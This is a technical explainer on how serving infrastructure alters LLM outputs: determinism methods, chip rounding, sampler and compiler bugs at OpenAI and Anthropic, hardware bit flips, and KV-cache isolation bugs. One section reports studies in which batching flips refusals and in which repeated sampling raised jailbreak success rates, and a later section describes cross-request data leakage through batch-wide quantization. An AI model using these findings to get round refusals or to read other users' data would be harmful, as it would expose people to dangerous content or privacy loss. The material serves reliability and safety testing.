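Most standard routines give a request the same result in any position in the batch, provided the batch size doesn't change. CORUN, the system built by Zhao and colleagues, therefore keeps the batch size fixed. It processes each prompt alone and then generates replies in a batch that always has 256 places, filling the empty ones with dummy tokens. It produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode.

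The padding is wasteful on a quiet server. With a single real request, CORUN became slower than the batch-invariant mode once the batch had more than 64 places. Users would also have to wait while the server processed other people's prompts one by one, so the method suits large evaluation and training jobs better than chat. Zhao and colleagues support their claim of determinism with a proof and a short test, in which each of three models gave identical replies to 32 prompts whether the prompts ran alone or in a batch. Those replies had at most eight tokens, too few to show a divergence as late as the one in the Feynman replies.

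With batch-invariant routines, LLM-42 or CORUN, results can still differ between types of chip. Yuan and colleagues reduce these differences with LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits but calculates in FP32. The order of addition still varies between chips, but the rounding differences are usually too small to change a token. ReproFuse, from Cooper and colleagues, fixes the order of addition and avoids the specialized arithmetic units that behave differently from one chip generation to the next. Its matrix multiplications gave identical results on all three chip types tested.

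In complete replies, ReproFuse eliminated differences between chips in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the twelfth, one token out of 381,426 changed. Cooper and colleagues traced the change to one chip's attention code, which ReproFuse does not control. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

In January 2026, Gond and colleagues suggested that cost was why companies mostly limited deterministic serving to debugging and verification. By August, Zhao and colleagues had cited DeepSeek-V4, which uses deterministic execution for debugging and for reproducible behavior in the later stages of training. Deterministic serving would make replaying a request much more informative to someone investigating a bad reply, because a complete log would be enough to recreate the exact text. On an ordinary, nondeterministic service, failing to recreate a temperature-0 reply is weak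 evidence of a fault.

### Refusals that change with the batch

Swapping "Queens" for "New York City" is harmless, but the same mechanism could lead a model to refuse a dangerous request on a quiet server and answer it on a busy one. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this by running the same prompts alone and in batches of up to 32 at temperature 0. Some prompts tested safety, such as harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Ordinary questions about knowledge and reasoning served as a control.

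The first study tested three small models. By automatic scoring, batching changed the result for 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary ones. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes in behavior. The rest were scoring errors, such as misclassifying a reworded refusal. This reduced the estimated rate to about 0.16%, or one prompt in 600, but that estimate depends on one person's judgment.

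A second study of 15 models found that safety results were no more likely to change than ordinary ones. Between zero and 2.39% of safety results changed, depending on the model, with 159 changes toward refusal and 81 toward compliance. These figures come from automatic scoring without the manual correction, so the true rates are probably lower. The models whose text changed most with batch size also had the most changed refusals, so developers can screen for the problem with little effort by measuring how much a model's text changes.

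Kadadekar also tested whether it mattered which other requests were in the batch and found no overall effect, but the test could detect only a change of 4.7 percentage points or more. Of the 31 replies that changed in a clear direction, 28 became less safe. That imbalance deserves a larger test, especially because the server's records confirmed that requests had shared a batch in only 22% of cases.

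The strongest evidence about the cause comes from a rerun of 55 cases that had changed before. With vLLM's standard routines, 22 changed again, but none did with batch-invariant routines, so fixing the order of addition removed the changes on this system. Because Kadadekar chose these cases for their instability, the rate of 22 out of 55 does not measure how common such changes are.

Batching can therefore change a refusal, but only when the model already gives refusing and complying almost equal probability. Under the definitions in the previous section, the harmful answer is a model-generated failure, because a correct implementation also produces it at some batch sizes. Making the server deterministic would give each of these requests the same answer every time, but for some requests that answer would be the harmful one. To make refusal reliable, the developer would have to train the model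 to favor refusal by a wider margin.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that determinism can make a model look safer than it is. They are mainly concerned with testing at temperature 0, which examines only one reply to each prompt. A harmful reply with a probability of 1% would appear in about 15% of sets of 16 samples, but a temperature-0 test would miss it if the top-scoring reply was safe.

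Joshi and colleagues report that attacks on LLaMA-3.1-8B succeeded 6% of the time at temperature 0 and 32% of the time when the attacker could draw eight samples. For a small DeepSeek model, the figures were 3% and 28%. They say the pattern appears "in our simulations", so the numbers are better read as an illustration than as measurements of these models. The attacker also gets one attempt in the first case and eight in the second. If every sample had a 5% chance of being harmful, eight attempts would succeed 34% of the time, even if a single attempt were equally likely to succeed at temperature 0 and under ordinary sampling.

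The argument is a good reason to test many samples, but it doesn't count against batch-invariant arithmetic. A deterministic server can still sample at a higher temperature if it derives its random numbers from a recorded seed, which LLM-42 and CORUN both support. A tester can then draw 1,000 varied replies and reproduce any harmful one exactly. Variation from batching is a poor substitute because it produces only replies that were almost as likely as the top one.

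Joshi and colleagues distinguish between identical output and a stable distribution of outputs, and they consider the second more important. By the second measure, a service can closely match its reference behavior without ever repeating a reply.

### When rounding affects training

Serving code is also used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates replies, a program scores them, and training code adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers often generate the replies with a fast serving engine that is separate from the training code. The engine and the training code round differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. The training code therefore adjusts one model using replies from a slightly different one.

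Thinking Machines tested the effect by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. Without a correction for the gap, the model's reward collapsed partway through training, at about the time the two sets of probabilities diverged sharply. Training went smoothly when the trainer reweighted each reply to correct for the difference. It also went smoothly without the correction when the company made the two programs' results bit-for-bit identical. The experiment involved one model and one kind of task, so it doesn't establish how often rounding causes a collapse.

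It does show that serving numerics can affect the weights. If a model learned a bad habit this way, the habit would count as model-generated, and fixing the serving code would help only in future training.

### The baseline for suspecting a fault

Before blaming a server for different replies, an investigator needs to know how much healthy servers differ. The comparison has to use the same model, number format and type of chip, under a similar load. Suppose a suspect server and a healthy one give different text for 85% of prompts at temperature 0. If they use different types of chip, that is ordinary for the BF16 models that Cooper and colleagues tested. If they use the same type, the study's maximum was 25%, so 85% needs an explanation.

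The scores where two replies first diverge are more informative than the amount of text that differs. In the BF16 tests by Cooper and colleagues, the top token typically led by only 0.125 at that point. In the first section's invented example, the English word "If" led the Korean word by 5. That is about 80 times as much as scores typically shift between chips, so rounding is very unlikely to explain the Korean word at temperature 0.

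At temperature 1, if rounding raised the Korean word's score by 0.063, its frequency would rise only from about 1 in 230 to 1 in 217. The same reasoning applies when checking a provider's output against a trusted copy of a model, since the check has to allow for ordinary variation but still catch larger changes.

A fault can also be too small to see in any single comparison. Averaging over many replies helps because it cancels out much of the variation from rounding. When Yuan and colleagues sampled replies from the DeepSeek model in BF16, the spread in average AIME'24 accuracy between setups fell from 1.7 points with 16 runs per setup to 0.4 points with 64. A fault that consistently lowered accuracy by 1 point could go unnoticed with 16 runs but would be noticeable with 64.

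## Faults in computing and choosing the next token

Some serving faults are obvious without statistics. On the afternoon of February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary requests with nonsense. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT goes off the rails with gibberish answers* (2024) describes replies that mixed Spanish and English, made up words or repeated phrases over and over. Griffin's *ChatGPT has meltdown and starts sending alarming messages to users* (2024) adds that some replies suggested ChatGPT was in the room with the user. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) includes a reply that ends by inviting the user to "share with there-forth combo desire!"

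OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces ChatGPT's nonsensical responses to a change meant to improve the user experience. Kernels, the routines that do a model's arithmetic on a GPU, gave incorrect results in certain GPU configurations, and the model picked slightly wrong token numbers. A token's number is its position in a list, so a nearby number may stand for an unrelated word. OpenAI did not explain whether the kernels corrupted the tokens' scores or the step that draws a token using them, and either fault would produce the same kind of gibberish.

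A model can often continue sensibly after one odd token, as it did in the Codex answer that switched to Korean. The ChatGPT replies stayed incoherent, which suggests that wrong tokens kept coming faster than the model could recover. Such visible damage probably helped OpenAI diagnose the fault. OpenAI reported finding the problem seven minutes after announcing an investigation, and ChatGPT was working normally within eight hours.

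### High scores for unlikely tokens

In 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. In a comment that Willison quotes, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same frozen file and ran the same software. "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen," he wrote.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes two faults from August 2025 that corrupted the choice of tokens but left the weights intact, and a third that sent some requests to the wrong servers. On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. An optimization meant to speed them up then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. A user who asked a question in English might see the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" in the middle of the reply, and a programmer might get code with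 obvious syntax errors.

The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic reversed the change on September 2. It did not affect people who used Claude through Amazon or Google.

Filters that normally remove unlikely tokens may not help against this kind of fault. In the first section's invented example, the Korean word had a score of −2 and a probability of 0.4%. If faulty arithmetic raised its score by 10, its probability would rise to 99%. A top-p filter set at 0.9 would then keep only the Korean word, because the filter uses the corrupted probabilities.

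Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. The check should catch Thai in an English reply, but it would probably miss a syntax error. It would probably also miss the Spanish that appeared in ChatGPT's replies, because Spanish uses nearly the same alphabet as English.

### A compiler bug behind a workaround

The other token-selection fault began in the same week and took longer to resolve. It involved top-p filtering, for which Anthropic typically uses a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999. The filter requires the server to rank the tokens by score. Claude's models are too large for one chip, so the scores are spread over dozens of chips that have to coordinate the ranking.

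In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, and engineers deployed a workaround. The cause was mixed precision, meaning that different steps of a calculation used different number formats. Claude's models compute token probabilities in BF16, but the part of the TPU that handles these operations works natively in FP32, so by default the XLA compiler can convert some operations to FP32 to save time. As a result, two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could use different versions of its score.

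A sampler could discard the highest-scoring token if it mixes number formats. In an invented example, the top token's FP32 score is 12.06, and at temperature 0 the sampler keeps only tokens that score at least as high as the top one. If it computes this cutoff in BF16, which can store only multiples of 0.0625 between 8 and 16, the cutoff rounds up to 12.0625. The top token's FP32 score is below that, so the sampler discards it.

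Tokens with lower scores would normally fail too, leaving the sampler with an empty list. But a score of 12.04 also rounds to 12.0625, so a token with that score would pass if the code used the rounded value. If the top score were 12.08, it would round down to 12.0625 and the token would pass, as it should. Tiny differences in the scores would therefore determine whether the error occurs.

On August 11, 2025, Anthropic's engineers added to the code a short program that reproduced the December error and showed that the compiler had been working as designed. They then rewrote the sampling code to correct the mismatch and better handle tokens near the top-p threshold. They deployed the new version on August 26 and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

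Removing the December workaround exposed a different bug, which the workaround had hidden by accident. The bug was in approximate top-k, an operation that finds the highest-scoring tokens quickly by accepting some mistakes among the less likely ones. One common design divides the vocabulary into groups, takes the best token from each group and ranks only those. A high-scoring token is lost if its group contains a better one, but the best token overall is always kept. On Anthropic's TPUs, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

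An engineer reviewing the August change would have seen a sound fix for a real error, but replies got worse after its release. The bug was also hard to observe. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and a short program that triggered the bug on TPUs gave the right answer on an ordinary processor. On TPUs, the result could change depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were enabled. This is probably because a compiler takes the surrounding code into account when it generates instructions, so adding a step to record a value can change the program being investigated.

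Anthropic first saw the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled that model back on September 4. It rolled back Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing that users' complaints matched the bug. Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025) stated on September 9 that a bug had affected some Sonnet 4 requests. But according to the postmortem eight days later, engineers had been unable to reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 despite extensive testing, and had rolled back the change as a precaution.

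The final fix replaced approximate top-k with an exact version and moved more operations to FP32, which slightly reduced efficiency. Anthropic warned that the corrected code might include slightly different tokens near the top-p threshold, so some users might benefit from adjusting their settings. A product tuned on the old code could therefore behave differently after the fix, even though the fix was correct.

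### Constraints that force an unfamiliar sequence

A sampler can also fail when the model's scores are correct. Tibo attributes the Korean passage in the Codex answer to a bug in constrained sampling that made the token sequence "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike those in the model's training data.

OpenAI has not published the tokens involved in the Codex case, but forcing the model to split the same text into different tokens would be enough to make it choose the wrong language. Suppose a model is about to write an opening brace and a quotation mark, which its vocabulary combines in one token. It gives this token a probability of 99.8%, the brace alone 0.15% and a space 0.05%. If the sampling constraint wrongly forbids the combined token, the sampler rescales the other two, and the probability of the brace alone jumps to 75%. The quotation mark can follow as a separate token, so the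 text looks normal. But this sequence of tokens was rare in training, which makes the model's next predictions less reliable.

A trusted copy of the model, given the same tokens, would produce the same scores as the server. The scores would therefore look correct at every step, including the steps that led to the Korean text. To find the fault, an investigator would also need to know which tokens the constraint had removed.

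Tibo and colleagues found the bug in the code before they confirmed that it explained users' reports of language switching. They estimated that it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A test of 500 sessions would on average include about one affected session, too few to noticeably change the overall score.

### Bit flips in weights and arithmetic

Hardware can produce errors even when all the software is correct. Heat, a voltage fluctuation or a high-energy particle can flip a bit, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. The effect depends heavily on which bit flips. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows one flip changing a value of about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷. The flip was in the exponent, the part of a floating-point number that sets its overall size.

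Researchers flipped bits in the instructions that a GPU was executing while it ran six small models. A single flip disrupted 21.7% of runs on average, and eight flips disrupted 85.6%. Many of these runs crashed, so the operator could at least see that something was wrong. Flips in the lowest bits caused crashes in about 17% of runs but silently changed the output in less than 1%. Flips in the highest exponent bit were much more dangerous because they silently changed the output in about 24% of runs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2.

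Chai and colleagues counted any changed token as an error, even if the answer was still right. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) instead measured accuracy on 13 tests. They used three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters and flipped one bit per run, either in an intermediate result or in a stored weight. They always chose the highest-scoring token, so random sampling could not account for the differences. The table gives average accuracy for the three models on three of the tests.

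| Test | No error | Arithmetic error at the first token | Arithmetic error at a later token | Weight error at the first token | Weight error at a later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 83.71% | 79.47% | 83.71% | 83.12% | 83.71% |
| GSM8K (math problems) | 61.22% | 59.97% | 60.47% | 59.02% | 60.23% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 42.43% | 38.48% | 41.99% | 37.43% | 41.85% |

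In BoolQ, the first token contains the answer, so later errors make no difference. The drop of about 4 points for arithmetic errors means a flip turned a right answer into a wrong one in at least 4 of every 100 runs. In the math and programming tests, the answer depends on many tokens. An arithmetic error affects a single step, while a corrupted weight can do further damage at every later step. The 5-point drop on HumanEval was the largest average loss in the main tests.

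Errors did the most harm near the end of the computation. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they injected errors into the last three or four of a model's roughly 30 layers, where little computation remains to dilute a wrong value. Within the last layer, the most sensitive operation was one that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one. An error there reduced the BoolQ accuracy of Microsoft's Phi model from 84% to 77%. Chai and colleagues found that the most sensitive component was the output layer, which produces the logits. In one small Qwen model, more than 18% of the errors that appeared in that layer changed the output. The normalization steps were the most robust, and generally fewer than 2% of the errors there changed the output.

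Huang's team found that early layers often corrected errors, but Chai's team found the first layer of one Llama model especially fragile, with an error rate close to 30%. The teams tested different models and defined errors differently, so an operator can't assume that the early layers of another model are safe.

Huang and colleagues compared how well four number formats recover from bit flips. BF16 did worst, FP32 second worst, and quantized integers best. BF16 has more exponent bits than FP16, so flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.2 gives nearly 7 × 10³⁷ in BF16 but about 13,000 in FP16. Yuan and colleagues found that BF16 is also the format most prone to ordinary rounding differences.

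These experiments measure how much harm a bit flip does once it has occurred, not how often flips happen in data centers, so we cannot tell from them what share of bad replies comes from hardware. Many chips have memory that automatically corrects single flipped bits, though this protection does not cover every part of a GPU. When Huang and colleagues flipped two bits in the same weight, Phi's average accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 64.0% after one flip.

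Operators can detect some hardware errors by repeating a small part of the computation. Huang and colleagues generated the first token twice and compared the results, which caught 82% of the harmful errors and delayed the first token by about 3%. The method mostly missed errors that had already damaged the stored results for the prompt, because both attempts used the same damaged data.

A checksum detects errors in arithmetic. If a chip multiplies two inputs, 2 and 3, by a weight of 4, the results, 8 and 12, should add up to (2 + 3) × 4, or 20. If a flipped bit changes the 12 to 44, the totals no longer match. But if the weight had changed from 4 to 5 in memory before the calculation, both totals would be 25 and the check would pass. Huang and colleagues applied such checks to the most vulnerable operations, about 30% of the matrix multiplication, and avoided 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss.

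Corrupted weights also complicate replay. A momentary calculation error is unlikely to recur, even on the same machine, but a damaged weight stays in memory until the server reloads the model. The failure can therefore recur on every replay there and look like a failure of the model itself. Replaying the request on a second machine would show the difference.

### Signatures and their limits

A sudden change of language is a common symptom of these faults. Incorrect kernels caused ChatGPT to mix Spanish into its English, a misconfiguration caused Claude to insert Thai and Chinese, and faulty constraints caused Codex to switch to Korean. In bit-flip experiments, Huang and colleagues saw DeepSeek's model switch from English to Chinese. The model's weights probably influenced which language it switched to, since English and Chinese were the two main languages in its training data. Because all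 these faults can produce the same symptom, a language change does little to identify which one occurred.

Comparing failures across machines is more useful. If a failure appears right after a software release and affects only one kind of chip, the serving system is the likely cause, because a failure caused by the model should appear wherever the same weights run. Both of Anthropic's token-selection faults affected its own API but not Amazon's or Google's platforms.

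Outsiders without access to the servers can see only part of this pattern. In August 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok received gibberish much like ChatGPT's in 2024. McKay (2026), in *Grok Is Having a Hard Time*, quotes a reply that began "app scale designs with that and to your horse choose batch." Сизов (2026), in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*, a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, says that reloading often solved the problem and that TechCrunch could not reproduce it. The gibberish appeared on Grok's website but not in replies from its account on X.

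This fits a fault on some of the servers. But the affected users who spoke to TechCrunch were using a version called Grok Lite, so the problem could instead be specific to that version. xAI did not respond to TechCrunch's questions. Grok's account on X called the nonsense a rare, temporary glitch, which does not identify a cause.

Subtler faults may leave no recognizable trace in the text. Suppose three sensible tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. If the sampler drops the first, it will choose the second about two-thirds of the time and the third about one-third. The reply might contain a less suitable word or a weaker line of code, but it would still make sense. Anthropic's own evaluations failed to detect the decline that users reported in August 2025. Willison (2025) quotes part of the explanation: "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes." The compiler bug remained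 in Opus 3 for more than two weeks, whereas OpenAI fixed ChatGPT's nonsense within hours.

Replaying a request can also miss these faults. Approximate top-k failed only at certain batch sizes, so a request that failed on a busy server might succeed when an investigator reran it alone. A fair test would use the same compiled program, chip type and batch size, with no added debugging code.

Engineers can test a suspect change without reproducing the fault by reversing the change and watching whether complaints stop, but this works best when nothing else changes. The routing error and the corrupted output had both affected Sonnet 4, and Anthropic was fixing them in the same few weeks as the compiler bug. So even if complaints about Sonnet 4 had stopped after the rollback, that would not have shown whether the compiler bug had ever affected it.

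## Faults in caching and batching

The KV caches of requests on the same server share GPU memory, and only the serving system's records show which data belongs to which request. If those records are wrong, the model may compute a reply from part of another user's conversation, or from data left over from an earlier one, even though the weights, arithmetic and sampler all work correctly.

### How the server keeps requests apart

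An engine such as vLLM reserves one large region of GPU memory at startup and divides it into numbered cache blocks. *KVGUARD* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the two records that control which requests use them. The block pool counts how many requests are using each block. The block table lists, for each request, the blocks that hold its text, in order. Before each step, the server copies the table rows it needs from the CPU to the GPU, which then relies on the copy.

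Suppose four blocks, numbered 0 to 3, each hold two tokens. Request A fills blocks 0 and 1. Request B starts with the same two tokens, so prefix caching lets it reuse block 0, and it stores the rest of its text in block 2. The pool's counts are now 2, 1, 1 and 0. Both requests now depend on block 0, so neither should write to it, but the hardware doesn't prevent it.

Suppose an error puts block 1 in B's row instead of block 2. Nothing crashes, because every block lies inside the region that the engine reserved, so the address is valid. In an ordinary program, a wrong address often points outside the program's own memory, and the operating system stops the program. Here, the chip reads A's keys and values, which have the same format as B's, and the model continues fluently as if A's words were part of B's conversation. The request log still shows only the text that B's user sent.

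### Bugs in vLLM and SGLang

Cheong and colleagues collected 29 bugs of this kind from the repair histories of vLLM and SGLang. In one vLLM bug, two requests both began with "It is", and the second was about to store its next word, "job", in its own block. The scheduler wrongly moved the second request's writing position back two tokens, into the shared block, so "job" replaced "is". Both requests then began with "It job", as did every later request that reused the opening.

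An SGLang bug freed a block that the prefix cache still needed. After a request finished, the server should have kept the block holding its opening, "It is", for reuse. Instead, it marked the block as free and gave it to a new request, which wrote "I see" there. When a third request arrived beginning with "It is", long after the first had finished, the cache found a match and supplied the keys and values for "I see".

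When GPU memory runs short, servers can move cached blocks to the CPU's memory and bring them back later. In another vLLM bug, a request containing "I see my dog" needed two such blocks. vLLM loaded only the one for "my dog" but recorded both as ready, so the model read whatever the other block had held before. vLLM could then reuse that block for other requests as if it held "I see".

Cheong and colleagues replayed each bug on the faulty and repaired versions of the software. In one case, dummy entries that pad a batch to a fixed size wrote into the blocks of real requests, and 30 of 64 replies differed from those of the repaired version. Most of the bugs had no visible effect in the replay, so a test that compared only replies would have missed them.

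Standard memory-checking tools miss them too. NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer treats the whole cache as a single allocation, so an access to the wrong block looks legitimate. KVGuard, the checker that Cheong and colleagues built, keeps a separate record of which requests may read or write each block and which token positions hold data written since the server last assigned the block. It compares the server's actions with this record at five points:

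- when the server assigns, shares or frees a block
- when it builds a request's row in the block table
- when it copies the row to the GPU
- when the chip looks up a block number
- when the chip reads or writes the block

In the "It job" case, the last check detects that the second request had read-only permission. KVGuard detected all 29 bugs and reported nothing on the repaired versions. It also found eight new bugs, three in vLLM and five in SGLang. Two of the eight did no visible harm because the current code ignores the bad data, but a later change could expose them, as removing a workaround exposed Anthropic's top-k bug. Of all 37 bugs, 23 showed up only in the GPU's copy of the table or in how the chip used it, so an engineer who examined only the records of assigned and freed blocks would have missed them.

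KVGuard increased the time per token by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang with a 14-billion-parameter model. With a 1-billion-parameter model, each token took up to 3.7 times as long, or up to 10.8 times as long when prompts were long. Cheong and colleagues therefore intend KVGuard mainly for testing new releases and investigating incidents.

Cloudflare, which serves open models to developers, uses a lighter check in production. *Smaller, faster, safer* explains that each page of cache memory carries a tag that changes whenever the server reassigns the page. The server aborts any request that is about to read a page with an unexpected tag. In tests, this reduced throughput by less than 1%. Cloudflare does not report how often the check has stopped a request, but says that at its volume even a one-in-a-billion mistake would occur regularly. A tag identifies a page's current owner, so the check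 would probably miss a forbidden write by a request that is allowed to read the page.

### Changing the neighbor and keeping the prompt

An investigator who has only the replies must infer this kind of fault from behavior. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* shows one way to do this, using one of the cache bugs its tool, GRIEF, found. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B school math problems with known answers and ran each problem alone, beside a normal request, and beside a request that triggered the bug. They repeated each condition ten times.

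Replies stayed stable when a problem ran alone or beside a normal request. Beside the triggering request, some replies were fluent but wrong, and the server reported no error. In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party, and 15 from her mother. The model gave the correct total, 87, every time the problem ran alone. In all ten runs beside the triggering request, it left out the friend's 24 and answered 63. In another problem, the model reached the correct answer, 20, but kept rechecking its work until it reached the length limit. The scoring program recorded 40, the last number in the unfinished reply.

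Any extra request changes the batch size and therefore the rounding, so replies in the solo runs and the triggering runs could differ even without a fault. The runs beside a normal request include this effect, so they show how much replies vary when nothing is broken.

Repetition makes luck an unlikely explanation. If every run had the same probability of producing 63, regardless of what ran beside it, the chance of getting 63 in all ten triggering runs and in none of the other 20 would be below one in 100 million for any value of that probability. This calculation assumes the runs are independent, but a server that forms the same batch each time will also repeat the same rounding.

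As another safeguard, GRIEF uses the near-tie test described earlier, which examines the first token where two replies differ. In the baby outfits example, one reply has "24 times 2" where the other has "24 multiplied by 2", a harmless first difference that rounding could easily cause. If "times" and "multiplied" were nearly tied, the test would miss a real fault. The pattern across the three conditions is stronger evidence in this case.

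The researchers also replaced the triggering request's text with unrelated text, and each wrong reply stayed exactly the same. So even when a reply contains nothing from another conversation, an investigator can't rule out this kind of fault. The study gives examples but not the share of math problems that the bug affected. In its early runs, GRIEF found seven faults that corrupted stored data or broke the isolation between requests. Five were in vLLM and two in SGLang, and developers confirmed all seven.

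### A flipped bit in a shared block

Hardware can damage a cache block that the server filled correctly. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) measured the effect by using software to flip single bits in vLLM cache blocks that held a system prompt shared by many requests to Qwen3-8B.

Each stored number has 16 bits. In 2,400 trials, when a bit flip produced repetitive nonsense, the flipped bit was almost always one of the three highest exponent bits. Flips in the other 13 positions almost never made the text incoherent, but they often changed what the reply said. In one reply about labeling an atom, "Helium" became "Oxygen". On average, a flip changed between 20% and 92% of the replies that used the damaged block, depending on the bit.

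Damage to a cached block affected only requests that shared the block's prefix. Yamamoto and Matsuura ran two groups of requests with different prefixes and damaged a block belonging to one group. In 120 trials, no reply in the other group changed. Among requests that shared the prefix, the rate of changed replies stayed constant over the next 100 requests because the server kept reusing the block without recomputing it.

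An application usually sends the same system prompt with every request, so a damaged cache block could make one product misbehave on one server while other products using the same model work normally. An investigator could easily blame the product's instructions. Rewording the start of the prompt would even stop the failures, because the server would have to compute new blocks.

A changed reply can still be correct, so in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) measured how often a bit flip turned a right answer into a wrong one. The table gives their results for the highest bit of the mantissa, the part of a number that holds its digits.

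| Test | Correct replies that changed | Changed replies that became wrong | Correct replies that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (programming) | 13% | 2.3% | 0.29% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.53% | 59% | 0.31% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 64% | 6.0% | 3.8% |

On both tests, a flip spoiled about 3 correct answers in 1,000, although the middle column makes trivia look far more vulnerable than programming. A program can be correct in many forms, so changes are common and usually harmless. A trivia answer is only a few words long, so it rarely changes, but a change often replaces the answer itself. The 59% is also somewhat too high, because the scoring program rejected some reworded answers. Yamamoto and Matsuura got 47% when they read the replies themselves. The programming figure is based on only four problems.

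Changing the batch without a flip altered 11% of the programming replies, nearly as many as a flip did, but made none of them wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a batch change made 1.5% of the answers wrong, while a flip made 3.8% wrong. Counting changed replies would therefore be a poor way to detect this fault, and a count of wrong answers has to be compared with the count from a healthy server.

Almost all the harm fell on questions that the model got wrong in some of 16 sampled answers even without the flip. On TriviaQA, these questions made up 11% of the test and accounted for all of the harm. If an investigator replays such a question on a healthy server and gets a wrong answer, the failure will look as if it came from the model. Only comparing error rates over many runs could show that the flip had made the failure more frequent.

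Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the blocks instead of the replies. Their modified server hashes each block when it is full and checks the hash before each reuse. If the hash has changed, the server discards the block and recomputes it. This caught all 120 flips in a test and did not noticeably slow requests that ran one at a time. But the test machine's CPU and GPU share memory, and most servers would have to copy each block between the two. The method should also catch an overwritten block, as in the "It job" case, the next time a request tries to reuse it.

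vLLM's maintainers declined the proposed patch because they considered a deliberate attack of this kind implausible in current deployments. Like the earlier bit-flip experiments, neither study shows how often hardware damages a cached block.

### Quantization across a batch

Requests in the same batch can also affect each other through the arithmetic. Some engines save time by converting the model's intermediate numbers to 8 bits as they run. An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so the engine has to map the range of the original numbers onto those values. *Leak Your Data Across the Batch* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes modes that take the smallest and largest numbers in the entire batch and divide the range between them into 255 equal steps.

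Suppose one request's numbers range from −1 to 1. When the request runs alone, the rounding step is about 0.008, so 0.1 becomes 0.102 and 0.3 becomes 0.298. If another request in the batch has numbers ranging from −50 to 50, the step is about 0.39, so the first request's 0.1 becomes 0 and its 0.3 becomes 0.39. This effect depends on what the requests in the batch contain, unlike ordinary rounding differences, which depend on the number of requests.

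Giving each token its own scale removes the dependence, and Foerster and colleagues note that it can also be faster on modern GPUs. Most 8-bit modes in language-model engines work this way. But at the time of the study, vLLM's built-in 8-bit floating-point mode used one scale for the whole batch by default, and SGLang offered the same setting as an option.

The code in these modes works as designed, so whether the result counts as a serving fault depends on the company's reference, as with compressed weights. Foerster and colleagues tested language models with at most 135 million parameters and two requests per batch, and measured changes in token probabilities, not in the quality of replies. The size of the effect in a large commercial service is unknown.

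### Replaying alone and with an empty cache

vLLM developer tianshu-Michael-yu (2026) reported that the LFM2 model occasionally produced nonsense, but only when prefix caching was on, which helped narrow down the cause. The block table used 0 to mark an empty place, but the code that read the table used −1, so it treated 0 as a real block, which many requests then shared.

In the other report, requests at temperature 0 produced up to seven different replies in 20 runs when prompts of different lengths ran together. The variation continued in vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which suggests that rounding was not the cause, and it continued with prefix caching off. The developer parasol-aser traced it to old block numbers that stayed in the block table when the server reused a row for a shorter request without clearing the end of the row. So turning off prefix caching is a useful test, but it cannot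 rule out every fault in the KV cache.

Running a request alone removes interference from other requests running at the same time, but it does not repair a cache block that is already damaged, so the investigator has to vary the traffic and the cache separately. The table shows what to expect in the simplest cases.

| Cause of the failure | Alone, same cache | Alone, empty cache | With other requests, starting from an empty cache |
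|---|---|---|---|
| Another active request overwrites this one's blocks | Disappears | Disappears | May return |
| A shared block is already damaged | Recurs | Disappears | Returns only if the damage happens again |
| One quantization scale for the whole batch | Disappears | Disappears | Depends on what the others contain |
| The model's weights | Recurs | Recurs | Recurs |

A failure that disappears when the request runs alone may not come from a caching or batching fault. Anthropic's top-k bug, for example, also depended on batch size. An investigator can check by keeping the number of requests constant and changing only their contents or lengths. A fault that depends only on batch size should remain, while a fault in the block table or a shared quantization scale may appear in some runs and not others.

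Reproducing rare faults takes many replays under realistic load. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, the Chinese company Zhipu traced garbled replies from its GLM-5 model to a conflict in KV cache reuse, which it could reproduce in only 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests under heavy load.

The word "cache" in an incident report is not enough to identify this kind of fault. A Claude Code bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and people called it a caching bug, although the KV cache was working correctly.

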